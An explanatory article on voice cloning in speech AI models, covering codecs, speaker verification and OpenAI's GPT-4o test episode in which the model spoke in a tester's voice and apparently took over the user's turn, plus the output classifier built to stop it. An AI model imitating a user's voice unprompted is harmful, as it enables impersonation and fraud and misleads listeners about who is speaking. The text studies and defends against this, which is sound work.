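# Unintended voice imitation and voice cloning in speech-generating AI models

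## How speech models produce and copy a voice

Speech-generating AI models turn text, recorded sound or both into spoken audio. Older systems learned from a limited set of studio recordings and spoke well only in the voices on those recordings. Current models learn from thousands of speakers, and many can reproduce a voice absent from their training data after a few seconds of sound. Using this ability on purpose, whether to dub a film or to defraud a bank customer, is called voice cloning. The same mechanism also produces voice imitation, in which a model starts to speak in the voice of the person it is talking with, without being asked. OpenAI observed this behaviour in 2024 while testing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode.

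### From sound to tokens

A digital recording is a list of numbers that track air pressure, often 24,000 per second. Predicting such a list directly is impractical because three seconds of speech contain 72,000 numbers at that rate, and each number has many possible values. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Microsoft's cloning system VALL-E, puts the count at 65,536 values per number in ordinary 16-bit audio.

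A neural codec converts sound into audio tokens, which are whole numbers from a fixed range. An encoder network compresses the sound, a quantiser replaces the encoder's output with tokens, and a decoder network rebuilds the sound from them. The codec's developers train the encoder and decoder together until the rebuilt sound is close to the original.

The encoder divides the recording into frames, each a small fraction of a second long, and describes each frame by a vector $h$ (a list of numbers). The quantiser looks this vector up in a codebook, which is a learned list of reference vectors, and notes the position of the nearest entry. A single codebook of practical size gives poor sound, so most codecs use several in a row, a method known as residual vector quantisation. *Absorbing Discrete Diffusion for Speech Enhancement* (2026) sets it out in two formulas. Let $e_j(k)$ be entry $k$ of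 codebook $j$, and start from $r_0 = h$. Then for each codebook in turn

$$c_j = \arg\min_k \lVert r_{j-1} - e_j(k) \rVert^2, \qquad r_j = r_{j-1} - e_j(c_j).$$

The token $c_j$ is the position of the nearest entry, and $r_j$ is the remainder after subtracting that entry, which passes to the next codebook. For example, suppose a frame is a single number, 7.3, instead of a vector, and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. The second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, so the quantiser picks 2, which leaves 0.3. The decoder adds 5 and 2 to get 7, and another codebook would reduce the remaining error.

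Real figures come from Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, who built a conversational model of that name at the French lab Kyutai. Their codec, Mimi, produces 12.5 frames a second and uses eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each. A three-second sample therefore yields

$$3 \times 12.5 \times 8 = 300 \text{ tokens.}$$

Each audio token carries 11 bits, since $2^{11} = 2{,}048$, so the three seconds of speech take 3,300 bits. A transcript of the same speech needs perhaps 150 bits, because English runs to three or four text tokens a second and each token in Moshi's 32,000-token text vocabulary is worth about 15 bits. Most of the remaining bits can describe how the words sounded, including the voice, the mood, the microphone and the room.

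Codecs differ a lot in how many tokens they use. The table compares Mimi with the codecs used in VALL-E, in Google's early system *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022), and in *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a speech model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

| Codec | Model | Frames per second | Codebooks | Tokens in three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | VALL-E | 75 | 8 | 1,800 |
| SoundStream | AudioLM | 50 | 12 | 1,800 |
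| MiMo-Audio-Tokenizer | MiMo-Audio | 25 | 8 | 600 |
| Mimi | Moshi | 12.5 | 8 | 300 |

Fewer frames make a shorter sequence, which suits live conversation, but each frame then needs more codebooks to keep the same bit rate. *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* (2026) stresses that frame count and codebook depth are not interchangeable for the model predicting the tokens, because codebook depth creates a small prediction problem within every frame.

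### Why the likeliest continuation keeps the voice

Once sound is a sequence of tokens, a model can learn it the way a language model learns text. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to each token in a recording, given all the tokens before it:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

To generate speech, the program uses the model to compute the probabilities of the next token, samples a token from them, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The codec's decoder turns the tokens into sound.

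Models trained this way learn to copy voices from the recordings, without needing speaker labels or an explicit cloning task. VALL-E and AudioLM both learned from Libri-Light, a collection of 60,000 hours of English audiobooks with some 7,000 readers. For VALL-E, Wang and colleagues cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 20 seconds. Almost any such stretch of an audiobook has one reader at one microphone in one room, so the next token is nearly always in the same voice, with the same echo. A model therefore predicts each frame much better if it works out from the earlier tokens who is speaking and where than if it spreads its probability over all 7,000 readers.

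When a trained model receives three seconds of a stranger's speech, those 300 or 1,800 tokens occupy the same place as the opening of a training recording. The most likely continuation is more of the same person in the same room, so the sample guides the model to copy the voice without any instruction in words. In VALL-E's main training stage, Wang and colleagues did not mark off part of each recording as the sample, because every opening stretch already serves as one for whatever follows. Researchers call it zero-shot cloning when a model copies a voice that was not in its training data, using one short sample and no further training.

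Borsos and colleagues tested how well AudioLM preserves a speaker's voice when it continues a recording. They gave the model three-second openings from people outside its training data and had it generate seven more seconds. A separate classifier, which they had trained to distinguish 291 speakers, identified the right person in 92.6% of the continuations. They also ran the model with only the tokens that represent linguistic content, without those that carry the sound of the voice. The model then spoke the right words in a different voice, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 3.2%, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Ten human listeners, asked whether the last seven seconds of a clip were real or synthetic, got 51.2% of 1,000 judgements right, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

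When a model continues an audio sample, it can copy more than the speaker's voice. VALL-E adds reverberation when the sample has it, and Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio adds audience cheers when it continues a talk show. MiMo-Audio also learned voice conversion (re-speaking one person's sentence in another's voice) from 16 examples placed in its context. The model could barely do this until training had passed roughly 0.7 trillion tokens, after which its ability rose steeply, even though the paper *MiMo-Audio* lists no voice-conversion task in the training mix.

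One of Xiaomi's demonstrations bears directly on unrequested imitation. Given the opening of a debate between two people, the model continues the debate in both voices. In general, the model continues with whichever speaker the context makes likely. In an audiobook this is the same speaker, but in a recorded conversation the other person is always due to speak again soon.

### Speaker embeddings and the threshold for a match

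Deciding whether an output copies somebody takes a measurement, and nearly all the work in this field uses the same one. A speaker-verification network converts a recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists it computes from other recordings of the same person. Closeness usually means cosine similarity. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

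The value runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two lists. For example, the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

The system reports the same speaker if the score is at or above a threshold, and a different speaker if it is below. Wang and colleagues found that pairs of genuine recordings of the same person averaged 0.754 on their verifier. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a closely related verifier and reported scores of around 0.17 for pairs of different people. A threshold halfway between these scores, at 0.46, would accept VALL-E's average output (0.58) as the person in the sample, but would reject its output when the first stage gets no audio sample (0.236).

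Scores vary around these averages, though, so any threshold will misclassify some pairs. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Engineers often summarise a verifier by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. A verifier that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%, while the one that Wang and colleagues used stays below 1% on standard tests.

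Similarity thresholds do not carry over reliably from one system to another. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a tool for making synthetic dialogues, flags a voice as inconsistent when similarity between turns falls below 0.9. The average pair of real recordings in the VALL-E study scored lower than that, but the two projects use different embedding networks, each with its own scale. Scores also vary with the type of speech. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) measured the open cloning model F5-TTS at 0.668 on audiobook readers and 0.217 on actors performing emotions. The model may copy emotional speech badly, or the verifier may judge it badly, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Either way, a threshold tuned on calm reading may give odd results on an agitated caller.

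### Three designs for a talking machine

A system can imitate its user without being asked only if some information about the user's voice reaches the part that generates sound and if that part can produce more than one voice.

The oldest common design for voice assistants is a chain of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice this way: one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. If the last model has a fixed voice, the chain meets neither condition. The user's audio goes no further than the transcriber, so the later models can't copy the user's voice even if they malfunction. The drawbacks are that the later models don't receive tone, accent or background noise either, and that delays add up, typically to several seconds, as Défossez and colleagues estimate.

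A text-to-speech model conditioned on a sample, such as VALL-E, takes in text and a recording of the voice to speak it in. The model is designed to copy that voice, so the imitation is requested, but the person who requests it may not be the person in the recording. Cloning also doesn't require much audio. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 openly available cloning models and found that similarity to the recorded voice rises quickly as the sample grows to about 8 to 12 seconds, then mostly levels off.

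Some models of this kind don't predict tokens one after another. Meta's Voicebox, for instance, learned to fill a masked gap in a recording from the sound on either side. This also leads it to copy the speaker's voice, since the most likely way to fill a gap in someone's speech is with the same person speaking. A developer can also put a model that copies the voice in a sample at the end of a processing chain and supply a recording of a paid actor. That model then doesn't receive the user's voice unless someone sets up the system to send it.

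Speech-to-speech models such as GPT-4o and Moshi take in the user's audio and produce audio in a single model, without an intermediate text step. The user's speech is therefore part of the context from which the model predicts its own speech. Both conditions can hold at once in this design, which makes unrequested imitation possible.

Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the user's voice survives inside such systems in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*. They trained a verifier to tell speakers apart using the models' internal activations instead of sound. On Moshi's activations, the verifier had an equal error rate of 6.4%, and it did about equally well at early, middle and late layers. The error rate was 28.5% for a second model, SALM-Duplex, whose input encoder began as part of a speech recogniser. Replacing that encoder with one built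 to reproduce sound faithfully lowered the error rate to 11.2%. A developer can therefore reduce the speaker information in the model by choosing an encoder that mainly captures words, but a good deal of it still remains. The experiment does not show whether the models use this information when they speak.

Developers' choice of tokens also affects how much of a speaker's voice a model can reproduce. Xiaomi's team passed real English recordings through several codecs and compared the voice before and after. Similarity was 0.85 for Xiaomi's own tokens, 0.74 for Mimi's and 0.12 for those of GLM-4-Voice, another speech model, whose tokens keep the words but lose most of the speaker's voice. Xiaomi's team decided against tokens of that kind because it wanted all the information in the speech signal to pass through the model.

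Developers usually keep a speech-to-speech model in its assigned voice by training it further on conversations in which the assistant uses that voice. This training makes the approved preset voice by far the most likely output, but the model can still produce other voices. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Live, its 2026 successor to the GPT-4o voice mode, therefore lists both predefined voices and safeguards against imitating a real person.

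### Why developers cannot simply take the skill out

A model that generates speech token by token picks tokens at each frame that fit the voice already in its context, including the voice of its own last sentence. It keeps its preset voice this way, rather than by playing back a stored recording, and it can copy a stranger's voice by the same process. If a developer trained the model to ignore the voice in its context, the approved voice would probably start to drift too. Users already hear a mild form of this drift. *MiMo-Audio* reports breaks in timbre when the finished model holds a conversation.

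Deleting a person's recordings from the training data barely reduces a model's ability to copy their voice. Kim and colleagues retrained a version of Voicebox from scratch without ten speakers, and the similarity between those speakers' voices and the model's copies fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. The model could still copy each voice from a sample, as it does for other speakers who weren't in its training data.

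The same team had more success with the opposite kind of training, which teaches the model to answer in a random voice whenever it receives a sample from a listed speaker. Similarity fell to 0.169 for the ten listed speakers, the level found between unrelated people, and only from 0.649 to 0.631 for everyone else. The method worked less well when Lee and colleagues rebuilt it on F5-TTS. Similarity was 0.510 for the listed speakers, and it dropped from 0.678 to 0.549 for people whose voices the model was supposed to keep. A simpler variant from the same paper reduced similarity to 0.106 for the listed speakers, but also to 0.290 for the others. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival technique, so their version of the method may not be the best one possible.

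One technique suppresses the voices of listed speakers without any training. It subtracts the direction associated with a listed speaker from the model's activations as the model generates speech. Other voices are unchanged because the intervention switches on only for listed speakers. The suppression is partial, and for people outside the training data, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488.

In at least one study, removing voices from a model worked less well when there were more voices to remove. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) measured how well a treated model separates voices to forget from voices to keep, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For speakers in the training data, the score was 0.95 with one voice to forget and 0.77 with fifteen. Kim and colleagues saw no such decline between one speaker and ten, so the limit may depend on the method.

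All of this work starts from a list of people to protect. A conversational product has to refuse every voice except a few approved ones, and its developer can't list all of its future users in advance. The developer could instead disguise the user's voice before the model receives it. Kuzmin and colleagues tried this with Moshi and raised the verifier's error rate from 6.4% to 36.9%. However, the answers' similarity in meaning to reference answers fell from 0.50 to 0.39, and the delay before a reply grew from 0.50 to 0.72 seconds. The other option is to leave the model able to copy voices and check its output by comparing the audio's embedding with that of the approved voice.

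## GPT-4o speaks in a tester's voice

The public learned of the imitation from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, a safety report published on 8 August 2024. At the time, only a few paying subscribers had Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature for spoken conversation with GPT-4o. The report's passage on unauthorised voices first discusses people who might misuse the model for fraud, then says that during testing OpenAI saw "rare instances where the model would unintentionally generate an output emulating the user's voice".

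The web version of the report includes a recording of one instance. According to OpenAI's caption, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. (Red teamers search a system for harmful or unexpected behaviour before release.) Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes a shift in the middle of an answer, from a male voice to a copy of the user's. In *ChatGPT unexpectedly began speaking in a user’s cloned voice during testing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, at least one listener thought the female voice after the shout was the tester still talking, until others pointed to the caption. The change was therefore a large one, from a man's voice to a woman's, and the copy could pass for the original with someone who wasn't expecting one.

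Press coverage tended towards horror. The data scientist Max Woolf wrote that "OpenAI just leaked the plot of Black Mirror's next season", as Tangermann reported in *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission*. The AI researcher Simon Willison was calmer. He took the report to mean that users would not be able to trick the product into using an unapproved voice, and he was annoyed only that OpenAI had also stopped it from singing. A month later, Al-Sibai's *It Turns Out ChatGPT's Voice Mode Can Scream* described the chatbot yelling "no!" at a tester in her own voice, but OpenAI's caption puts the shout before the change of voice, a difference that matters for working out what went wrong.

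### Four phases of testing

OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. From early March to late June 2024, they tested successive checkpoints, saved states of a model during its training.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
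| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple exchanges in real time |

In the first three phases, the testers used an internal OpenAI tool. In the fourth, they talked to the model through Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, as a customer would. The tester counts for the four phases add up to 170, so some people may have taken part more than once.

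OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safety measures as OpenAI developed them. The testers covered impersonation, among other topics, but the obvious way to test for it is to ask the model to copy somebody. Imitation that nobody asks for is more likely to turn up in ordinary conversation with the model.

OpenAI's automated tests were unlikely to catch the voice imitation. In most of them, a text-to-speech system read existing written questions aloud, GPT-4o answered, and OpenAI scored only the words of the answer, so a change of voice would not have affected the score. The synthetic questions also left out much of what a real microphone picks up, such as traffic or a second person talking. OpenAI acknowledges both gaps in its report and gives an unexpected voice as an example of what a transcript misses.

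### How rare is rare?

OpenAI published no count or rate for the imitation. It did not say in which phase the instances occurred or which versions of the model produced them, and it gave no speaker-similarity score for the copies. The word "rare" might refer to replies or to whole conversations, which makes a real difference in speech, where replies are short and numerous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fault strikes one reply in 1,000, independently each time. The chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ replies is

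$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

which is 0.5% for a conversation with 5 replies and 3.9% for one with 40.

Further training had evidently not removed the behaviour by the time of the report. OpenAI writes that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model", and that a separate classifier (a model that checks the output) ends the conversation when it happens. The model version is not given, but this wording at least partly rules out a fault confined to a half-trained checkpoint from March, which would be of little interest by August.

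### Noise, or a missed end of turn

OpenAI has published one clue to the cause, in a footnote to the web version. According to the footnote, some instances correlated with short, often inaudible voice messages from the user. People produce such messages when they cough or when they use the feature in a noisy place, such as hands-free in a car. OpenAI adds that live speech involves more turns than text chat, and that more of these turns are cut off or malformed. The PDF, dated the same day, has neither the footnote nor the clip.

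This describes the circumstances of some instances but doesn't explain the mechanism. The driving example suggests that some of the evidence came from people using something close to the finished product, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

Two explanations deserve a test against the clip, and a small piece of probability helps to separate them. At any moment the next sound in a conversation belongs either to the assistant ($A$) or to the user ($U$). Given the context $c$, meaning everything in the conversation so far, the probability of the next audio token $s$ is

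$$p(s \mid c) = p(A \mid c)\,p(s \mid A, c) + p(U \mid c)\,p(s \mid U, c).$$

OpenAI has not described any explicit switch between speakers inside GPT-4o, so the formula is only a way of sorting failures. The product works as intended only if $p(U \mid c)$ stays near zero while the software plays the model's output and the sound predicted for the assistant, $p(s \mid A, c)$, is in the preset voice, and either condition could fail.

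Ars Technica suspected that background noise caused the imitation, according to heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*. OpenAI puts a recording of the approved voice in the system message, which comes before the conversation, and it trained the model to answer in that voice. The user's speech then joins the same context. Ars Technica compared the effect of noise to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model is processing. Here, odd sounds in the user's audio would accidentally weaken the approved sample's influence, and the user's voice is the obvious alternative to copy. In terms of the formula, the model is still predicting the assistant, but $p(s \mid A, c)$ has shifted to the wrong voice.

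Some evidence supports the noise explanation. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor audio and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable in general. One listener in the forum thread thought that a strange noise on the tester's side had set off the outburst. But noise better explains why the model might leave its assigned voice than why it said what it did next. If only the voice had failed, the assistant should have continued its own answer in the tester's voice.

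The alternative is that the model ran past the end of its turn and predicted what the user would say next. A chat model normally ends its reply with a special marker, and the surrounding software then stops generating and waits for the user. If the marker doesn't come, the most likely continuation is the user's next line, so a text model writes the user's message for them. A speech model would say it, most probably in the user's voice. Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio does much the same thing when it continues a debate in both speakers' voices. In this case, the model copies the voice correctly for the speaker it is predicting, and the error is that $p(U \mid c)$ rose when the model should have stopped.

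The clip offers mixed evidence for this explanation. People often say a sudden "No!" when they interrupt someone, and the listener who thought the tester was carrying on evidently heard nothing in the words to suggest otherwise. But a forum listener heard the "No!" in the assistant's male voice, so if it was the start of the user's turn, it came out in the wrong voice. OpenAI's caption also describes the model as continuing "the sentence". If that sentence was the assistant's own, the voice changed partway through the assistant's turn, as the noise explanation predicts. The clip is a short excerpt from a longer conversation and isn't enough to decide between the explanations.

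Later reports from ordinary users favour the explanation that the model missed the end of its turn. One person in the same forum thread had two ChatGPT sessions talk to each other to solve a problem, with a rule that every speaker, including the human, had to announce themselves. After a few rounds, one session announced the user by name and said, in the user's own voice, that this was of course a good point. The user had selected a female preset voice, and the product then blocked the response. Another person had asked about Python. The model finished the answer shown on screen, kept talking, and then replied to itself in a strange version of the user's voice, beginning with "yeah". In a separate thread, *Advanced voice mode cloned my voice and replied to itself as me*, a user reports a similar self-reply a minute and a half into a recording.

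In all of these posts, the model apparently took over the user's side of the conversation along with the user's voice. The posts are unverified, and the experiment with two sessions and spoken name tags made a mix-up likely. Still, the models involved were probably closely related to the one in OpenAI's clip, since, as Willison notes, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model until GPT-Live replaced it.

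Google's speech models also make turn errors. In *Gemini Live api answering its own question*, a developer who had set up Gemini to interview military veterans complains that it repeats questions without listening for a reply and answers its own questions. The developer's posted code instructs the model to wait patiently if the user is silent, and sets it to treat the user as finished only after two seconds of silence. The developer doesn't mention any change of voice. Apparently a system can take the user's turn and still keep its preset voice, so a turn error alone may not be enough to cause imitation.

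Other developers describe related faults. *Gemini Live API models 'inputTranscription' hallucinations* describes a model responding to user speech that never happened, while the team's own speech detector registered nothing. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Native Audio Live API wrong turn detection*, Strictly_Group reports that the model falls silent mid-response and the log records a detected turn, even though the developer had switched detection off. These reports show that speech products can get turn-taking wrong, but some of the errors may lie in the software around the model, so they are weak evidence about what happened inside GPT-4o.

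Echo may cause some of the cases in which an assistant answers its own question. In *Bug in Advanced Voice Mode*, a ChatGPT user whose assistant kept repeating itself suspected that it was picking up its own output and processing it as the user's speech. Such an echo would not contain the user's voice, so it doesn't explain the imitation.

Noise and a missed end of turn can also work together, and this combination best fits OpenAI's footnote. A cough or a burst of road noise gives the model a user turn with hardly any words. The missing speech could make the user's speech a more likely continuation and raise $p(U \mid c)$. The noise would trigger the error, and the model would use the user's voice because it was predicting the user's turn. This is a conjecture, but OpenAI could test it by replaying conversations with and without added coughs and reading transcripts of the imitated speech.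 Words that continue the assistant's answer would suggest a lost voice sample, while words that reply to it would suggest a missed end of turn.

### Distortion and screaming

People group other voice mode faults with imitation because they are just as unsettling. In spring 2025 a Reddit user posted a video in which ChatGPT, speaking in the preset voice "Sol", explains a calculation about download speeds. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Suddenly Starts Speaking in Terrifying Demon Voice*, describes a crackle that gradually builds until the assistant is screeching almost unintelligibly. Other users reported high-pitched whistles, unsettling laughter and a voice that changed every couple of paragraphs. A Wired reporter had already encountered static during longer conversations with the 2024 test version.

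The "demon" voice is a distorted version of the preset voice and doesn't resemble anyone in the conversation. It develops gradually, while the voice in OpenAI's clip changes suddenly. Accumulated error is a plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it on this case. The model predicts each slice of sound from its own earlier output, so a slightly noisy slice makes the next one more likely to be noisy. The repetition bug fits this explanation, since one user heard the voice become more warped with every repeat.

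Speaker embeddings would separate the two faults, because imitated speech should score high for similarity to the user's recordings and a distorted preset voice should score low. A voice that changes every few paragraphs without settling on the user's would also count as drift. Both faults can occur in one incident. The person who had asked about Python heard the copy of their voice become extremely distorted, and then the model played a little tune.

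In a video that Al-Sibai describes, a user asks ChatGPT to scream. The assistant first replies that it can't because it is "just text-based", then screams twice when the user insists. Because the user asked for the screams, the episode is relevant to which sounds a developer should permit and has little to do with the model losing its assigned voice.

### Two assumptions that no longer held

People who use a voice assistant tend to assume that it has one voice and that it uses their speech only to understand what they mean. Older systems guaranteed both, because they transcribed the user's speech, gave the text to a language model, and read the reply aloud in a fixed voice. One of the users who heard a copy of their own voice had been told by the assistant that it wrote text and then converted it to speech. The user pointed out that such a system would be unlikely to fail in this way.

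GPT-4o has no such guarantee. OpenAI describes it as a single network that processes all inputs and outputs. The approved sample and the user's speech both reach it as audio, and OpenAI has not described any component that marks the sample as the voice to copy and the user's speech as something only to listen to. Laptop Mag attributed the mimicry to Voice Engine, OpenAI's separate text-to-speech model, but that conflicts with OpenAI's description of a single network.

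The model has to tell the recordings apart by their position in the conversation and by what it learned in training. A cough, a truncated message or an unclear end of turn disrupts those cues.

OpenAI also had a reason to keep the user's voice in GPT-4o's input. It trained the model to answer questions about a speaker's accent with a hedged guess, for example that the person sounds British, which the model could not do from a transcript alone. So the company put its controls on the output voice instead.

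## How OpenAI held GPT-4o to approved voices

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to favour an approved voice and used a classifier to cut off the output if the voice changed anyway. heise online counted four approved voices in Advanced Voice Mode in August 2024, all of which OpenAI had developed with voice actors.

### Training on answers in the approved voice

A model such as GPT-4o learns first from large, varied data (pre-training) and then from example conversations with ideal answers (post-training). OpenAI reports that in every audio example used for post-training, the ideal answer matched the voice of a sample in the system message.

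Call the sample $v$, the user's speech $u$ and the audio tokens of the ideal answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$. OpenAI doesn't give its training objective, but the standard one lowers

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid v, u, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Audio tokens encode the voice as well as the words, so an answer with the correct words in the user's voice still has incorrect tokens. The correct answer is in voice $v$ regardless of who the user is, so the model learns to take its voice from the system message.

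The formula also suggests two weaknesses in this training. Each token depends on the earlier tokens in the answer, which are always in the approved voice in the training examples, so a model trained only on these examples gets no practice returning to that voice after a slip. The usual objective also covers only the assistant's tokens, so the model's predictions for the user's turn stay much as they were after pre-training. This matters if the model continues past the end of its own turn.

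OpenAI published no figure for how much imitation remained after this training. It did publish figures for a related risk, that the model would identify people by their voices. Correct refusals of such requests rose from 0.83 in an early version of GPT-4o to 0.98 in the deployed one. Without similar figures for imitation, outsiders can't tell how much the training reduced it and how much the classifier still had to catch.

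### A separate check on the sound

The classifier is a standalone model that runs while GPT-4o generates audio. OpenAI describes its task both as detecting a voice that isn't on the approved list and as blocking output that doesn't match the chosen preset voice. The second rule is stricter because it also forbids switching from one approved voice to another. OpenAI probably applies the stricter rule, since its test set included samples in other system voices.

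Most of OpenAI's other safeguards for speech work on transcripts, but this one has to analyze the audio. The description suggests that it receives only GPT-4o's output and the preset voice. If so, a cough or road noise from the user can't disrupt it the way it may disrupt GPT-4o. Such a check also works whether GPT-4o has stopped following its voice sample or has started speaking the user's next line.

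OpenAI has not published the classifier's design. It calls the system a "speaker match classifier" in a footnote to the web version of its safety report. That name could describe either a system that compares speaker embeddings or a network trained to recognise a few known voices. Researchers have documented the general method for checking a voice in a live stream, but OpenAI's system may differ from it.

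### Streaming speaker verification in general

Burke, Raj and Kinahan (2026), in *Target Speaker Identification*, built a system of this kind from open models, intended for hearing aids that amplify one chosen person. They computed a reference embedding from 57 seconds of that person's speech. The software split incoming sound into 500-millisecond pieces, separated the speakers, joined the pieces in pairs and computed an embedding for the result. It then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the reference, and reported that the chosen person was speaking if the distance was below a threshold. The delay was about a second.

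Burke and colleagues tested the system on podcast episodes, with the host as the chosen person. At a threshold of 0.70, it recognised a median of 56% of the host's speaking time, and 91% of the speech it attributed to him was his. At a looser threshold of 0.75, it recognised 68% of his speaking time, but 78% of the speech it attributed to him was his.

A check on a preset voice makes the same comparison but flags a voice that does not match, so with a strict threshold it often interrupts the approved voice. At its strict setting, the podcast system would fail to confirm the approved voice for 44% of the time that voice is speaking, which is far too often if each failure ends a conversation. GPT-4o's output should be easier to check than a podcast with an average of 18 speakers because it normally contains one voice and comes straight from the model.

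Using more speech for each decision reduces both kinds of error. A short clip contains only a few speech sounds, so its embedding depends heavily on which ones they are. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Short Segments*, measured how quickly a strong standard verifier gets worse as recordings get shorter.

| Length of speech | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.97% |
| 3 seconds | 2.4% |
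| 2 seconds | 5.2% |
| 1 second | 18.4% |

Training on one-second clips lowered the last figure to 10.3%, and adding a module that fills in typical speaker traits lowered it to 8.3%. However, the improved system was worse than the standard one on three-second clips, at 3.2% compared with 2.4%.

A longer reference recording also helps. In *DAME*, Jung, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a standard verifier had an equal error rate of 4.3% when comparing five seconds of a known voice with one second of test speech, against 1.0% on full recordings. Having a reference longer than the test speech is closer to OpenAI's position, since a developer can record a paid actor for as long as it likes.

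A speaker verifier's accuracy depends on recording conditions as well as clip length. On telephone calls, *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (Gautam, 2026) reports results no better than 28.7% from clips shorter than a second. That figure is pessimistic for GPT-4o, because a developer can check the model's output before it passes through a phone line or microphone. But GPT-4o's speech is synthetic, and developers typically train speaker verifiers on real speech alone, as *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) notes. Developers therefore need to test a verifier's accuracy separately on a model's output.

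A longer window delays the check. If the product plays audio as soon as the model generates it, a check that needs two seconds of speech lets the user hear about two seconds of the wrong voice. Holding the audio back until the check is complete would prevent this, but every reply would start later. GPT-4o responds in 320 milliseconds on average, so a one-second hold would make the wait about four times as long. Both problems shrink if the model generates speech faster than the product plays it, because the classifier can then check audio the user hasn't heard yet. OpenAI doesn't say how long its window is or how much speech a user hears before the system cuts off the audio.

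A developer can also judge several windows together, which Gautam recommends but did not test. Suppose that one-second similarity scores average 0.7 for the preset voice and 0.3 for an imitation, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 is then one standard deviation from each average and misjudges 16% of windows. Averaging $k$ independent scores divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, so using four seconds of speech reduces the error to 2.3%, and using nine seconds reduces it to 0.13%. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring windows of speech resemble each other, so their scores are not independent.

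A sensible compromise is to stop at once if the score is very low and wait for more speech if it is borderline. The jump from a man's voice to a woman's in OpenAI's clip would probably score very low. If a user sounds rather like the preset voice, a copy of that user would take longer to detect.

Streaming also multiplies the chances of a false alarm. Five minutes of speech contain 300 one-second windows. If each had a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in the conversation would be

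$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%.$$

An error rate that looks excellent for a single decision can therefore be much too high for a whole conversation.

### The published results

In OpenAI's internal evaluations, the detection system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the system voice, the preset voice the model is supposed to use. The test set included samples in other system voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. Only the clips with a voice from the prompt are examples of the model copying a speaker from its input.

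OpenAI also gives two standard measures for the classifier over a conversation. Let $TP$ be the number of unapproved voices it caught, $FN$ the number it missed and $FP$ the number of times it stopped an approved voice. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

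OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful". The word may exclude copies of voices close to the preset, which are the hardest to detect. If OpenAI's staff used similarity scores like the classifier's own to help decide what was meaningful, the 100% figure would be partly true by definition.

The figures for other languages come from a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken, and OpenAI warns that performance varies between them. Recordings from its red teamers had helped reveal such differences. The company acknowledges that it disconnects more conversations than necessary outside English, which it calls a problem of quality and usability. These disconnections stop the approved voice without cause, and recall is the same for English and other languages, though heise online took OpenAI's statement to mean that the risk of imitation is higher outside English.

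The precision figures barely show the problem. Before rounding, they could be as close as 0.955 and 0.954, or nearly two percentage points apart. A plausible cause is that speaker embeddings also carry information about language, as Gautam discusses, so a preset voice may score lower in Hindi if its reference recording is in English.

### Precision depends on the mix of test cases

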